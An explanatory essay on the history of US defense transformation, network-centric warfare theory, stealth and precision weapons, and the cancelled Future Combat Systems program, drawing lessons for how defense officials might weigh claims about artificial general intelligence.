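# Network-centric warfare, the Future Combat Systems failure, and defense skepticism about AGI

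## What transformation, network-centric warfare and Future Combat Systems were

In 2009 the US Department of Defense cancelled Future Combat Systems (FCS), the Army's plan for new brigades of a few thousand soldiers each, built around light vehicles, robots and sensors that would share information over a wireless network. In April, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in his *SecDef Budget Statement* (2009) that he would recommend cancelling the vehicles, and a Pentagon memorandum formally ended the program in June. By then the Army had spent about $14 billion according to RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army commissioned, or about $18 billion according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated*. The RAND researchers called FCS the largest and most ambitious acquisition program the Army had ever planned.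 They wrote that its failure eroded confidence, both inside and outside the Army, in the Army's ability to buy weapons.

Some of the captains and majors of 2003 are generals now, and they hear claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. Some of these claims are familiar, such as that information technology is about to let one side see, decide and act faster than any enemy, and that whoever hesitates will lose. Officials who remember FCS have a reason to be wary, though they may not be. FCS was also only one program, and the causes of its failure may or may not apply to AI.

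### The ideas behind the program

FCS grew out of an older idea, the revolution in military affairs (RMA), which holds that new technology, combined with new concepts and organization, can abruptly change how wars are won. The usual example is the fall of France in 1940. The French and British had about as many tanks as the Germans, but the Germans had massed theirs in armored divisions, fitted them with radios and trained their crews to fight alongside aircraft, and France collapsed in six weeks.

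Transformation was the Pentagon's program of the early 2000s to bring about such a change deliberately, by rebuilding US forces around information technology. The administration of George W. Bush made it a major goal soon after taking office. O'Rourke (2006), in *Defense Transformation*, a briefing for Congress, defined it as "large-scale, discontinuous, and possibly disruptive changes" in weapons, ways of fighting and organization. Another edition, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Transformation*, says the administration wanted more speed, precise firepower, operations that combine the services, and network-centric warfare, among other things. It also notes that money might move away from existing "legacy" equipment, and from the traditional contractors to firms that had done little defense work.

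Network-centric warfare is the doctrine that linking sensors, commanders and weapons multiplies a force's fighting power. Suppose a small drone spots an enemy tank behind a hill. In an older force, the drone's operator radios a headquarters, a staff officer plots the position and picks a unit, and the order travels down to a gun crew. By then the tank may have moved. In a networked force, the tank appears on every screen in the area within seconds and the best-placed gun fires. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Network Centric Operations* (2007), proponents expected this shared picture to improve decisions and let commanders coordinate complex operations over long distances.

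FCS was the Army's largest attempt to apply the doctrine. The Army wanted a "system of systems" in which separate vehicles, sensors and weapons would work as one unit through a network. By the end, the plan comprised 14 manned and unmanned systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) "Spin-Outs" and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* (2009), and the Army meant them to replace, among other things, the M-1 Abrams tank and the M-2 Bradley infantry fighting vehicle. The new systems included an infantry carrier, a cannon, a medical vehicle, small drones, and sensors that soldiers would leave on the ground.

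The vehicles were to be much lighter than the ones they replaced, so they would carry less armor. Information would make up for this, because crews who knew where the enemy was could avoid a fight or shoot first. The Army's slogan was "see first, decide first, act first". The crews' safety therefore depended on the network, since a crew that lost it would be in a thinly armored vehicle without the information meant to protect them.

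### How the Pentagon buys a weapon

A weapons program starts with a requirement, a written statement of something the military needs to be able to do. *Defense Acquisitions* (Schwartz 2014), a guide for Congress, describes three systems, one for setting requirements, one for budgeting and one for developing and buying equipment. Officials may decide that different training or tactics would meet the need without a purchase. If they do want equipment, analysts compare the alternatives by cost, risk and effectiveness. The chosen program must then pass a series of checkpoints that the Pentagon calls milestones.

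Technology development begins at Milestone A. Companies build competing prototypes, engineers try to make immature components dependable, and officials refine the requirement and set cost caps. The aim is to learn whether anyone can build the system at an acceptable price before the government commits to it.

Milestone B moves the program into full development, and most programs formally begin there. According to Schwartz, officials must by then have validated the requirement, obtained an independent cost estimate and included the money in the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan. The program must also have reduced its risks, such as technology that may not mature and parts that may not work together, enough to justify a full commitment. Once a program passes, officials approve the cost, schedule and performance goals used to measure its progress. Stopping the program also gets harder after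 this point, because contractors have hired people and the service has built its plans around the delivery date. FCS passed Milestone B in May 2003.

During development, engineers combine the components into one working system and test it. The program can enter production at Milestone C if the design is stable, the software is mature enough and the system has passed its tests. Troops try out a small first batch under realistic conditions before full-rate production begins. The program reaches what the Pentagon calls initial operating capability when a unit has received enough equipment to begin using it. Operating and maintaining a weapon can account for up to 70 percent of its lifetime cost.

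Two terms from this process recur in the history of FCS. A technology readiness level (TRL) rates a technology's maturity from 1, when scientists have observed its basic principles, to 9, when the finished system has worked in actual missions. A lead systems integrator (LSI) is a contractor that manages and integrates a whole program for the government, as Boeing and Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) did for FCS.

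The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviews the Pentagon's major programs every year. It compares what a program was supposed to deliver with what it has delivered and reports to the legislators who control the money, but it cannot cancel anything itself. In 2008, its auditors pointed out that the Army's cost estimate for FCS had barely changed although the number of systems had fallen from 18 to 14. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the 24th in the series, covers 104 of the most expensive programs, in a portfolio on which the Pentagon expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion.

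Parts of this acquisition process have changed since FCS. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to dismantle its 22-year-old joint system for setting requirements and return the job to the individual services, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* reported. Since 2020 programs have also been able to choose among six acquisition routes, one of which allows five years for rapid prototyping or fielding. But GAO still treats Milestone B as the normal start of development for a major program and Milestone C as the start of production.

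### Why officials must judge AGI before it exists

Definitions of AGI vary more than the short one above suggests. Some cover only work a person can do at a computer. Others require a system that can learn any new job about as readily as a person can, and a few add physical tasks. Two forecasters who both say "AGI by 2030" may therefore be predicting quite different things, so a forecast is hard to interpret unless the forecaster defines the term.

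However AGI is defined, defense officials cannot wait to see whether it arrives. GAO found in 2026 that major programs take on average more than 12 years to deliver a capability. It expects that figure to rise, because several programs have missed interim milestones without reporting a later delivery date. A program that starts in 2026 and takes the average time will deliver its first equipment in 2038 or later. Its designers have to assume something about the AI of the late 2030s, even if only that it will resemble today's. If they leave AGI out and it arrives in 2030, they may deliver a weapon designed for a kind of war that is no longer fought. Counting on AGI is also risky, because the force will lack a capability it planned on if AGI does not arrive.

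The 12-year figure comes mostly from ships, aircraft, missiles and similar hardware. An AI model is software, which can reach its users much faster, so the argument applies less to the model than to the equipment, data centers and organizations that would surround AGI. Officials can also learn a good deal by testing current models. But nobody has yet delivered an AGI system for them to test, and they still have to make decisions that depend on forecasts about it.

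### Capability, fielding and war-outcome claims

People arguing about a military technology are often disputing different claims, because one sentence can contain several that each need different evidence. A city considering electric buses faces the same problem on a small scale.

The manufacturer tells the city that its bus can run 200 miles on one charge. This is a capability claim, a claim that a technology can do a given thing. The city can settle it by driving the bus until the battery dies, preferably in winter with passengers aboard.

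The mayor then announces that the whole fleet will be electric by 2030 for $400 million. This is the civilian equivalent of a fielding claim, a claim that a military will have the technology working in its units by a given date and at a given cost. Even a perfect test drive is weak evidence that the city will succeed. Judging the claim requires looking at chargers, depots, mechanics and suppliers, and at how the city's earlier projects have gone.

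Finally, somebody predicts that commuters will give up their cars for the new buses. The military counterpart is a war-outcome claim, a prediction that the technology will determine who wins. The buses may arrive on time and run well while commuters keep driving. War is even less certain because the enemy is trying to make the prediction fail, and can hide, jam the network, copy the technology or fight somewhere it does not help.

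FCS rested on claims of all these kinds. The capability claim was that a network could tell crews enough about the enemy to stand in for armor. The fielding claim was a date for initial operating capability. RAND records that the May 2003 baseline set it for December 2010, and that by 2007 it had moved to August 2015. Four years of work had therefore brought the first brigade no closer. On the outcome of wars, the Congressional Research Service reported that proponents of network-centric warfare promised "an overwhelming war-fighting advantage".

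For a military to win because of its own new technology, the technology has to work, the military has to field it, and it then has to prove decisive against an enemy who adapts. Suppose, for illustration, that an official gives the first of these a probability of 90 percent, the second 50 percent if the first holds, and the third 40 percent if both do. The promised victory then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18 percent, even though the official is nearly sure that the technology works. When a program collapses because its managers could not integrate or pay for it, the collapse is therefore little evidence against the claim that the technology works. The RAND researchers took something like this view of FCS as a whole, judging that the Army's intent was "largely correct" and that the execution was at fault. They were much harsher on one capability, writing that Iraq and Afghanistan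 had shown that no tactical intelligence then achievable could substitute for physical protection.

The multiplication covers only one side. A military may fail to field a technology that its rival fields successfully, and the technology may then decide the war in the rival's favor. A poor procurement record is a good reason for a military to doubt its own delivery dates, but not a reason to think the technology won't matter.

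### Believing a false promise and dismissing a true one

An official who judges any of these claims can err by believing a false promise or by dismissing a true one. The first error wastes money and time and takes equipment from people who need it now. Gates made this point in the 2009 speech, arguing that every dollar the Pentagon spends to "over-insure against a remote or diminishing risk" is a dollar it cannot spend on its people or on the wars it is fighting. The second error leaves a force without a capability that an enemy may have. This error is much harder to see, because a technology that nobody funded leaves almost no trace until somebody else uses it, whereas FCS left behind contracts, audits, hearings and a 374-page RAND study. For this reason alone, officials who rely on institutional memory probably overestimate the danger of credulity.

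Better evidence makes officials less likely both to back false claims and to dismiss true ones. With the same evidence, they can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. How much proof to demand therefore depends on the loss from each error. Let C be the loss from backing a claim that proves false, L the loss from dismissing one that proves true, and p the probability that the claim is true. Backing the claim has the lower expected loss when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (C + L). If the two losses are equal, the claim has to be more likely true than false to justify backing it. If L is nine times C, a probability above 10 percent is enough.

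This arithmetic shows why an official might reasonably prepare for AGI even if it will probably not arrive on schedule. It also shows how a salesman can win the argument without evidence, by describing a loss so large that even a tiny probability justifies preparing. The people who offer a figure for L for AGI often have something to sell, and nobody has a reliable one.

Officials seldom face a single yes-or-no choice. The milestones let them spend a little on investigating a promise before committing far more to building it, and they can accept one part while rejecting another, as Gates did in 2009. In one speech, he ended the FCS vehicles, by then estimated to cost $87 billion, and said he wanted more confidence in "the program strategy, requirements, and maturity of the technologies" before going further. He also ordered the Army to speed up the first batch of other FCS equipment and extend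 it to all its combat brigades.

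## 1973–1991: Precision weapons, stealth and their skeptics

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and in 18 days the Israeli air force lost more than 100 combat aircraft. It was flying some of the best American planes against modern Soviet-built air defenses. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook et al., 2003), a history written for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, relates that at the same loss rate NATO's air forces would have lasted only weeks in a war with the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies.

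On the ground, Soviet forces outnumbered US forces. A US company waiting for Soviet tanks to come into view could expect to face a battalion, at odds of three to one or worse. Lin (2026) recounts in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* that the United States had responded to Soviet numbers in the 1950s by threatening to use nuclear weapons. By the 1970s the Soviet nuclear arsenal had grown so large that few people believed the threat.

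Harold Brown, a physicist who became defense secretary in 1977, and William Perry, the under secretary in charge of research, wanted to offset the Soviet advantage in numbers with precision weapons, stealth and sensors. Their effort is now known as the Second Offset. Perry told the Senate in 1978 that US forces should be able to see every important target on the battlefield, hit whatever they could see and destroy whatever they could hit. The country could then deter a war without competing "tank for tank, missile for missile". Much of the research was already under way. Perry's predecessor, Malcolm Currie, had asked Congress in 1976 to put $4.2 billion, almost 40 percent of the Pentagon's research and development request, into weapons for the conventional battlefield.

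### Assault Breaker

DARPA began Assault Breaker in 1978 to destroy the later waves of a Soviet attack before they reached the front. Van Atta and colleagues describe a chain that started with an aircraft flying some distance behind NATO's lines. Its radar, called Pave Mover, could pick out moving vehicles because their echoes return at a slightly different frequency from those off the ground. A data link carried the radar picture to a ground center, where operators combined it with other intelligence and chose a target.

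A missile then flew toward the tanks, steering at first by its own motion sensors. Because the tanks would move during its flight, the radar tracked both them and the missile and sent the missile a corrected course. Over the target area, the missile released submunitions, small weapons that each searched for a tank. General Dynamics's version glided while a heat sensor scanned the ground, then steered itself into the tank. Avco's rival design, Skeet, fired a metal slug from about 100 meters up. Skeet cost a fifth to a tenth as much but could search only about a fiftieth of the area.

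DARPA tested the components before the full system, and it kept at least two contractors competing on the radar, the missile and the submunitions. It abandoned one type of seeker that failed drop tests in 1980. The final trials were in late 1982 at White Sands, New Mexico. After several failures, five General Dynamics submunitions directly hit five tanks.

This was good evidence that submunitions could find and hit tanks, but much weaker evidence that the whole chain would work, because the tanks were parked, a ground radar stood in for the airborne one, and Skeet hit nothing. Robert Fossum, the DARPA director who had approved the program, had worried from the start that it was "fragile" because it linked many devices that nobody had tried together in combat.

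### How stealth works

A radar sends out a radio pulse and listens for the echo. An object's radar cross section, σ, measures how strongly it reflects the pulse, and is roughly the cross-sectional area of a metal sphere that would return the same echo. The pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft and the echo spreads on its way back, so the echo's strength is proportional to σ/R⁴, where R is the distance. The radar's maximum detection range is therefore proportional to the fourth root of σ.

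This makes stealth hard, since designers must cut the cross section by a factor of 16 just to halve the detection range. If they can cut it by a factor of 10,000, a radar that would have detected the aircraft at 200 miles detects it only at 20. Radars spaced so that their coverage overlaps at the longer range then leave wide gaps in coverage.

Most of the reduction comes from shape. A rounded fuselage always has some part facing the radar, and the corner where a wing meets the body can bounce a pulse straight back. A flat panel tilted away from the radar reflects most of the energy elsewhere, as a tilted mirror does with a flashlight beam. The edges between panels still scatter some energy, and coatings absorb part of what is left.

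Designers had known some of this for years but had added it to aircraft as an afterthought. In 1974 a Pentagon official, Chuck Myers, suggested building a combat aircraft around it, and named the idea "Harvey" after the invisible rabbit in a play. DARPA paid several companies to study it. Lockheed, which DARPA had not invited, joined without pay. In 1975 a Lockheed engineer, Denys Overholser, came across a translated 1966 Soviet paper in which the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev showed how to calculate the radar reflections of certain simple shapes. Within six weeks Lockheed had a computer program that could predict the radar cross section of an entire aircraft, as long as the aircraft was made up of those shapes. The F-117 has its odd, faceted body because of that limitation.

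The Air Force was unenthusiastic because the aircraft would be slow and clumsy and would have to fly at night. Currie won its support only by agreeing that the money would not come from its existing programs, above all the F-16 fighter. Lockheed then built two small demonstrators under the code name Have Blue, each about a quarter of the F-117's eventual weight, with no weapons or pressurized cockpit. Both crashed during the program, but by then they had shown that an aircraft of this shape could fly and was difficult for radar to detect.

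Perry ordered a full-size aircraft on a four-year schedule that skipped the usual development prototypes. He chaired a review every two months and made the decisions himself. The Air Force received its first F-117 in 1981 and had 59 by 1990.

### What the skeptics said

The Air Force did not acknowledge the F-117 until 1988, so stealth played little part in the public argument over weapons in those years. In 1981 Democratic Senator Gary Hart and Republican Representative William Whitehurst founded the Military Reform Caucus in Congress. They drew on analysts such as Franklin Spinney, who worked in the Pentagon, and Pierre Sprey, who had helped shape the F-16 and the A-10 attack aircraft.

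The reformers argued that each generation of weapons cost so much more than the last that the services could buy fewer and fewer. Complex equipment, they said, also broke down more often, and maintaining it used up money that should have gone to training. They wanted larger numbers of simpler weapons, and realistic tests before the Pentagon bought anything. They had some evidence from Vietnam, where the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile that was supposed to transform air combat, had hit its target only about one time in ten.

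GPS is a satellite system that lets a receiver work out its position from timed radio signals. According to Lin, many people in the 1970s doubted that it was technically feasible, and in 1977 GAO criticized the project because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. Soldiers and pilots had never had such a device, and most of its later uses did not exist yet, so their failure to ask for it was poor evidence about its value, although GAO's criticism was reasonable as a point of procedure. Even in 1991 a portable receiver weighed eight kilograms. GPS now guides nearly every US vehicle, aircraft and missile, and the military worries about depending on it too much.

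### The Gulf War and GAO's audit

The weapons got a large-scale test in January 1991, when a US-led coalition attacked the Iraqi forces occupying Kuwait. The coalition bombed for 43 days and launched its main ground offensive only in the last 100 hours. F-117s flew about 1,300 sorties, roughly 3 percent of some 40,000 air-to-ground sorties, and the Iraqis damaged none of the aircraft. The Pentagon reported that the F-117s dropped 2,040 bombs, 80 percent of which hit their targets.

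GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) reports that 92 percent of the munitions used in the bombing were unguided, although television viewers saw guided bombs fly down ventilation shafts. The guided 8 percent accounted for about 84 percent of the cost, because a laser-guided bomb cost more than $30,000 on average and an unguided one $649.

GAO's auditors also checked the F-117 wing's own records and found that 535 of its 1,677 reported hits either lacked supporting video or conflicted with other information. In some cases an analyst had noted that the bomb was a dud or had struck the wrong bunker. The true hit rate was between about 55 percent, if all the doubtful hits are excluded, and 80 percent, if they are all counted. F-117s also released bombs on only 75 percent of their planned strikes, mostly because of bad weather. GAO multiplied the two rates and estimated that a planned strike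 had a 41 to 60 percent chance of hitting its target.

In a covering letter, GAO compared this last range with the Pentagon's 80 percent. The comparison is unfair because the 80 percent counted only bombs that pilots had dropped. The Pentagon conceded that its figure was exaggerated, but replied that even two hits for every five bombs was a "quantum leap" over earlier bombing. The records support that reply. Credited hits fell a median of about five meters from the aimpoint in the cases where analysts had measured the distance.

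Manufacturers had made bigger claims than the Pentagon. Lockheed said that 30 F-117s struck 37 targets on the first night and caused Iraq's air defenses to collapse. GAO found that the F-117s had hit 21 of the 37, and that many other aircraft had also attacked the air defenses. On the fifth day, Air Force intelligence still described the system as "down but not out". Texas Instruments advertised its guidance kit with the words "one target, one bomb". GAO sampled 20 targets and found that each had received at least two bombs, with an average of four. But a former Air Force secretary had estimated that hitting a target the size of an aircraft shelter took 300 bombs in Vietnam and 9,000 in the Second World War. Compared with those figures, an average of four was still a revolutionary improvement, even allowing for a comparison chosen to favor the new weapons.

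Stealth's own contribution is harder to judge. GAO noted that F-16s and the older F-111Fs had each flown at least as many night strikes as the F-117s, without losing an aircraft. The F-111F, which carried laser-guided bombs but was not stealthy, also had a better record than the F-117 against the targets that intelligence analysts assessed. But after the coalition lost two F-16s in a large daylight raid on Baghdad on the third day, planners sent only F-117s and cruise missiles against the center of the city.

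GAO's broadest conclusion was that there was "no apparent link" between what an aircraft or munition cost and how it performed. This was close to what the reformers had been saying, and GAO gave much credit to cheap or old equipment such as the A-10, the B-52 and the unguided bomb. Air & Space Forces Magazine, whose publisher lobbies for the Air Force, responded to an earlier summary of the audit with *GAO Launches a Dud*, which found it "difficult to imagine worse military advice". The magazine had a point, because analysts had assessed the damage to only 357 of 862 strategic targets, and often only after several kinds of aircraft had bombed the same one. With data that poor, GAO could easily have missed a real link.

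The audit is more damaging to claims about what the weapons could achieve against an army. More than 70 percent of the tanks in three Republican Guard divisions, among Iraq's best, were still intact when the ground offensive began, and the hunt for mobile Scud missile launchers produced no confirmed kills. The coalition also had nearly six months to prepare, and it fought in open desert against an enemy that hardly used its air force or electronic countermeasures. The war therefore gives stronger support to the Second Offset's claims about capability than to any claim about the outcome of wars. The political scientist Stephen Biddle later attributed much of the result to Iraqi mistakes on the ground, while other officers and analysts based a general theory of war on the victory.

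### Why some programs succeeded and others did not

The F-117 succeeded partly because engineers had already resolved its hardest question with Have Blue. They still found plenty of problems while Lockheed was building the full-size aircraft, but they knew how to fix them. Designers also knew which Soviet radars they had to defeat and could measure whether they were succeeding.

They also had seventeen years between Myers's suggestion and the Gulf War. For most of that period, secrecy protected the program from the yearly fights over money and requirements that slow other weapons programs. Secrecy can also protect a bad idea from criticism, so Perry funded parallel work on detecting stealth aircraft.

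DARPA's small Praeire drone of the 1970s led to the Army's Aquila, which failed despite having a prototype and the same Soviet enemy to plan against. Branches of the Army quarreled over who would own Aquila and kept adding requirements. Its cost rose almost tenfold, and the Army gave it up in 1987. Israel based a drone called Pioneer on the same DARPA design. The US Navy bought it in 1985, and Pioneers flew nearly 300 reconnaissance sorties at the start of the Gulf War. The claims about what small drones could do were correct, even though the Army had failed to field one. A stealthy cruise missile for three of the services, begun in 1986, also failed. The Pentagon cancelled it after its estimated price rose from $728,000 to more than $2 million apiece.

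The Second Offset survived such failures because its programs were separate. A drone could fail without grounding the F-117. Assault Breaker was the one part that really was a system of systems, and the Army and the Air Force took it apart because each had other priorities and neither wanted to depend on the other. The radar became JSTARS, an Air Force surveillance aircraft. Two of these flew in the Gulf War while still in development, and once spotted 80 Iraqi vehicles heading for the Saudi town of Khafji in time for aircraft to stop them. The missile became the Army's ATACMS, and troops fired 32 of them in the same war. DARPA's own short history, *Assault Breaker*, counts both among the program's successes, and each was useful by itself.

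But the missiles of 1991 carried a warhead for soft targets such as supply sites and missile batteries, and JSTARS could not correct their course in flight. Perry had wanted a radar to guide a missile full of tank-hunting submunitions onto a moving column, but no such system existed when the Warsaw Pact dissolved. The Army kept working on a tank-hunting version of ATACMS for another decade, then cancelled it in 2003, the year FCS passed Milestone B.

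## 1991–2001: The theory of network-centric warfare

Soviet officers took Assault Breaker more seriously than the US services did. From the late 1970s they wrote that warfare would change as militaries linked their sensors, computers and long-range precision weapons into what they called a reconnaissance-strike complex. Such a complex could attack important targets across an enemy's country almost simultaneously. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* credits Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, with calling this a "revolution in military affairs" in 1982.

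Andrew Marshall read these articles as head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small staff that compared US and Soviet strength. In his foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), Marshall recalls that his office first saw Soviet anxiety as an opportunity and concluded that more US investment in such systems would be useful because it would worry Moscow further. By 1991 he wanted to know whether the Soviets were right. Their alarm was poor evidence that they were, since DARPA had shown only parts of Assault Breaker and the Soviet writers were extrapolating to a finished system. Marshall gave the question to Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer on his staff.

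Krepinevich answered in July 1992 that they were probably right. He thought forces might become ten times as effective as similar ones from the previous 10 to 20 years, provided militaries changed their organization and ways of fighting along with their equipment. He compared the Gulf War to Cambrai, the 1917 battle in which the British first used tanks in large numbers. He thought the United States was at a stage comparable to about the early 1920s, with the equivalent of the German armored divisions still to come.

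Nobody could have refuted this forecast at the time. Krepinevich admitted that no battle had yet proved the revolution real, and he allowed it another decade or two. He also used historical cases already known to have mattered, whereas an analyst in 1920 would have had to pick the tank and the aircraft carrier out of a longer list of candidates. But he drew a useful warning from the same history that a revolution need not favor any one side. Both sides in the American Civil War were slow to adapt to rifled weapons, and both the United States and Japan mastered the carrier.

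He also did not expect later enemies to be as passive as the Iraqis of 1991. He thought they would try decoys, tunnels, jamming and constant movement, or acquire nuclear weapons. Many readers noticed mainly the technology. Marshall's office later replaced the term "military-technical revolution" with "revolution in military affairs", largely because people kept treating the revolution as only a matter of equipment.

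Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 1994 to 1996, returned the emphasis to technology. He argued that the services were already buying, in separate programs, the sensors, communications and precision weapons for a "system of systems". Once these were connected, he predicted, a commander would see nearly everything of military importance in an area 200 miles on a side. In 1996 the Joint Chiefs published Joint Vision 2010, their official vision of future war, which made maneuver, precision strikes, protection and supply all depend on "information superiority". The document gave less explanation of how superior information would lead to victories.

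### From a shared picture to a won battle

Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski, who later ran the Pentagon office that promoted the theory, and John Garstka, a technical adviser on the Joint Staff, tried to fill that gap. In *Network Centric Warfare*, a 1998 article in the Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, they argued that networks would do for military forces what they had done for the most successful companies. Garstka then wrote a book with David Alberts, a Pentagon research director, and Frederick Stein. Their book, also titled *Network Centric Warfare*, was the fullest early statement of the theory. The Pentagon published it in 1999, and two computer companies, Sun Microsystems and EMC, later reprinted it.

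Robb's *Modern Militaries and a Network Centric Warfare Approach* lists the steps of the theorists' argument as Alberts summarized them. A well-networked force shares more information. Sharing improves the information and gives everyone the same picture of the battle ("shared awareness"). Units that see the same picture can coordinate without waiting for orders ("self-synchronization"), and commanders can act sooner on what they know ("speed of command"). As a result, the force accomplishes more of its missions.

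The theorists could point to the Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability as a working example of networking and sharing. It pooled radar data from several ships and aircraft, so that a ship could fire at an incoming missile using radar data from another ship or aircraft. The book warned that connecting troops on the move would be harder, and that what it called the "stubborn last mile" would be short of bandwidth for years.

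They used Wal-Mart as an example of shared awareness. Its checkout scanners recorded about 90 million transactions a week, and any department manager could see what had sold, what was left, what was in transit and what neighboring stores held. By one estimate, Wal-Mart spent less than 3 percent of sales on distribution, while competitors spent 4.5 to 5 percent.

The book's best military evidence is an Air Force comparison of F-15C fighters that had a data link with F-15Cs that had only voice radio. The linked fighters' kill ratio, the number of opponents shot down for each fighter lost, was more than twice as high. Geometry explains part of the difference. If a missile can fly 40 miles but the crew cannot tell friend from enemy beyond 20, the crew can use only a quarter of the area the missile covers. They can use all of it if another aircraft identifies the target and passes the information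 along. However, air combat suits the theory unusually well, because there are few aircraft and no hills or buildings for them to hide behind.

Wal-Mart was again the business example for self-synchronization. When a store sold a General Electric light bulb, news of the sale went at once to GE's factory, which made another, so Wal-Mart no longer needed a central purchasing department to place the order. The military example was an experiment in Korea in October 1998, in which Army helicopters, Navy patrol planes and other aircraft shared one picture of hundreds of North Korean commando boats and divided the targets among themselves. About a tenth as many boats got through as with the usual methods, and the defenders finished in half the time. The result was impressive, although some of the forces existed only in a simulation.

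The business example of speed of command was bond trading. Customers of the bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell could complete most trades in US government bonds in two seconds on its automated system, whereas a large customer dealing with traders had needed 30 to 90 seconds. The military example was the Taiwan Strait crisis of the mid-1990s, in which Vice Admiral Clemins used e-mail and video conferences to cut the planning for two carrier groups from days to hours, though nobody was shooting at the carriers or jamming the e-mail.

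The evidence was weakest for the claim that networking wins wars. In one model of attacks on anti-aircraft missile sites, aircraft working in the old way destroyed almost none. Networking the sensors and aircraft improved the result, and when the analysts also let the Army fire its ATACMS missiles, the force destroyed virtually every site. The gain therefore came partly from an additional weapon. The theory's supporters nevertheless wrote that an enemy who loses half of something important at the outset loses his strategy too, and added, "That stops wars." They called this "lockout", a term they took from business cases such as the victory of VHS videotape over Betamax, though a few pages earlier they had conceded that lockout was an unproven hypothesis.

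### The early critics and their answer

Colonel T. X. Hammes of the Marine Corps replied to the 1998 article in the same magazine with *War Isn't A Rational Business*. He objected that Cebrowski and Garstka promised total battlefield dominance over enemies who would have no choice but to submit, and that they supported this promise with business studies.

The Wal-Mart example shows why the objection is a good one. Wal-Mart's scanners work because manufacturers such as GE want their products tracked and print bar codes on them for that purpose. An enemy tank crew tries to avoid being tracked, so it parks under trees, turns off its radio and may set up a plywood decoy in the next field. Companies that fall hopelessly behind also usually cut their losses, but a government or a guerrilla movement may fight on for years.

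Alberts and colleagues answered such criticisms in an opening chapter on "myths". They treated business experience as a source of hypotheses to test, and wrote that anyone who called network-centric warfare "the answer" had misunderstood it. They conceded that better information would not make up for unsuitable weapons and that acting faster could sometimes do harm. They wrote that "nobody knows" whether dependence on networks would make US forces more vulnerable, and they wanted testers to attack any proposed network before the military relied on it.

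These concessions make the theory more sensible but also much weaker. If speed helps only in some circumstances, and networks help only with the right weapons, training and organization, a general has no reason to expect an advantage until someone has tested the particular force against a particular kind of enemy. Much of the book makes stronger claims than its opening chapter. Its authors expected up to tenfold gains in combat power in some missions.

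### Why possible links are not combat power

The book also gave a mathematical reason to expect large gains. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, had proposed that the value of a network grows roughly as the square of the number of its users. A network of n users has n(n − 1)/2 possible links between pairs. Ten vehicles have 45 possible links and 100 vehicles have 4,950, so ten times as many vehicles have 110 times as many links. Alberts and colleagues count each link once in each direction, which doubles both figures but doesn't change how fast they grow. They also call the growth exponential, but it is quadratic, which is far slower.

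The count of links is correct, but most of the links have little value. A tank crew needs to talk to its own platoon, its commander, the artillery and a few neighbors, but seldom to a fuel truck 30 miles away. If each vehicle has useful links to six others, 10 vehicles have 30 useful links and 100 have 300, so the network's value grows in proportion to the size of the force.

All those links also have to share the same radio spectrum. Suppose a channel can carry 90 messages a minute. With 10 vehicles, each pair can exchange two messages a minute, but with 100 vehicles on the same channel, each pair gets one message every 55 minutes. Engineers can add channels or have each vehicle broadcast to everyone at once, but broadcasting can send commanders more reports than they can follow. If every vehicle reports to all the others every ten minutes, a commander in the smaller force receives about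 one report a minute, while a commander in the larger force receives one every six seconds while trying to fight. Software can filter the reports if its designers know in advance which ones will matter.

False reports spread through the same links. If each vehicle has a 1 percent chance of entering a false sighting in a given hour, the shared picture has about a 10 percent chance of gaining a new error in that hour with 10 vehicles and a 63 percent chance with 100. An error on the shared map can mislead everyone, whereas without the network it would mislead mostly the crew that made it. The network also gives others the chance to notice and correct the error, so the net effect depends on whether they can check it.

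Alberts and colleagues suggested that better shared awareness could prevent disasters like NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. US intelligence officers had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. One officer doubted the target but failed to get the doubts through in time. Better communication might therefore have helped, although it might equally have delivered the wrong coordinates sooner.

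The authors deliberately wrote of "potential" value and warned that tighter links are not always better. Commanders and anyone paying for the network need to know how much of that potential a force will realize, but they cannot calculate it from Metcalfe's formula.

### Task Force XXI

The Army had run a large field test of these ideas, in an effort it called digitization, before Cebrowski and Garstka published their article. According to *Force XXI Battle Command Brigade-and-Below (FBCB2)* (2018), Army leaders expected that commanders with better information would make better tactical decisions and make them faster. GAO's *Battlefield Automation* (1995) had advised the Army to set specific, measurable goals for each planned experiment. The Army's hypothesis was that if it properly integrated technology and doctrine, its forces would gain in lethality, survivability and tempo. It did not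 specify how large these gains should be, and the word "properly" allowed supporters to blame any failure on poor integration.

For the experiment, called Task Force XXI, the Army modified more than 900 vehicles in a brigade of about 5,000 soldiers from the 4th Infantry Division. *Task Force XXI* (Hanna, 1997), an early account by an Army lieutenant colonel, describes the equipment. Each vehicle got a GPS receiver and a computer whose map showed friendly units and known enemy units. Radios passed the data around the brigade over what the Army called the Tactical Internet. The vehicles reported their own positions automatically, while enemy positions came from drones, JSTARS aircraft and scouts.

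After months of training, the brigade spent two weeks in March 1997 at the National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, fighting mock battles against the center's resident opposing force. Instruments recorded where units moved and whom they hit, so evaluators could compare the brigade with ordinary brigades that had fought the same opponent. Forty-eight firms sent 1,200 people to support the network, about one for every four soldiers, and the organizers did not let the opposing force jam or hack it. These conditions favored the network, but the brigade was fighting with prototypes that its soldiers were still learning to use.

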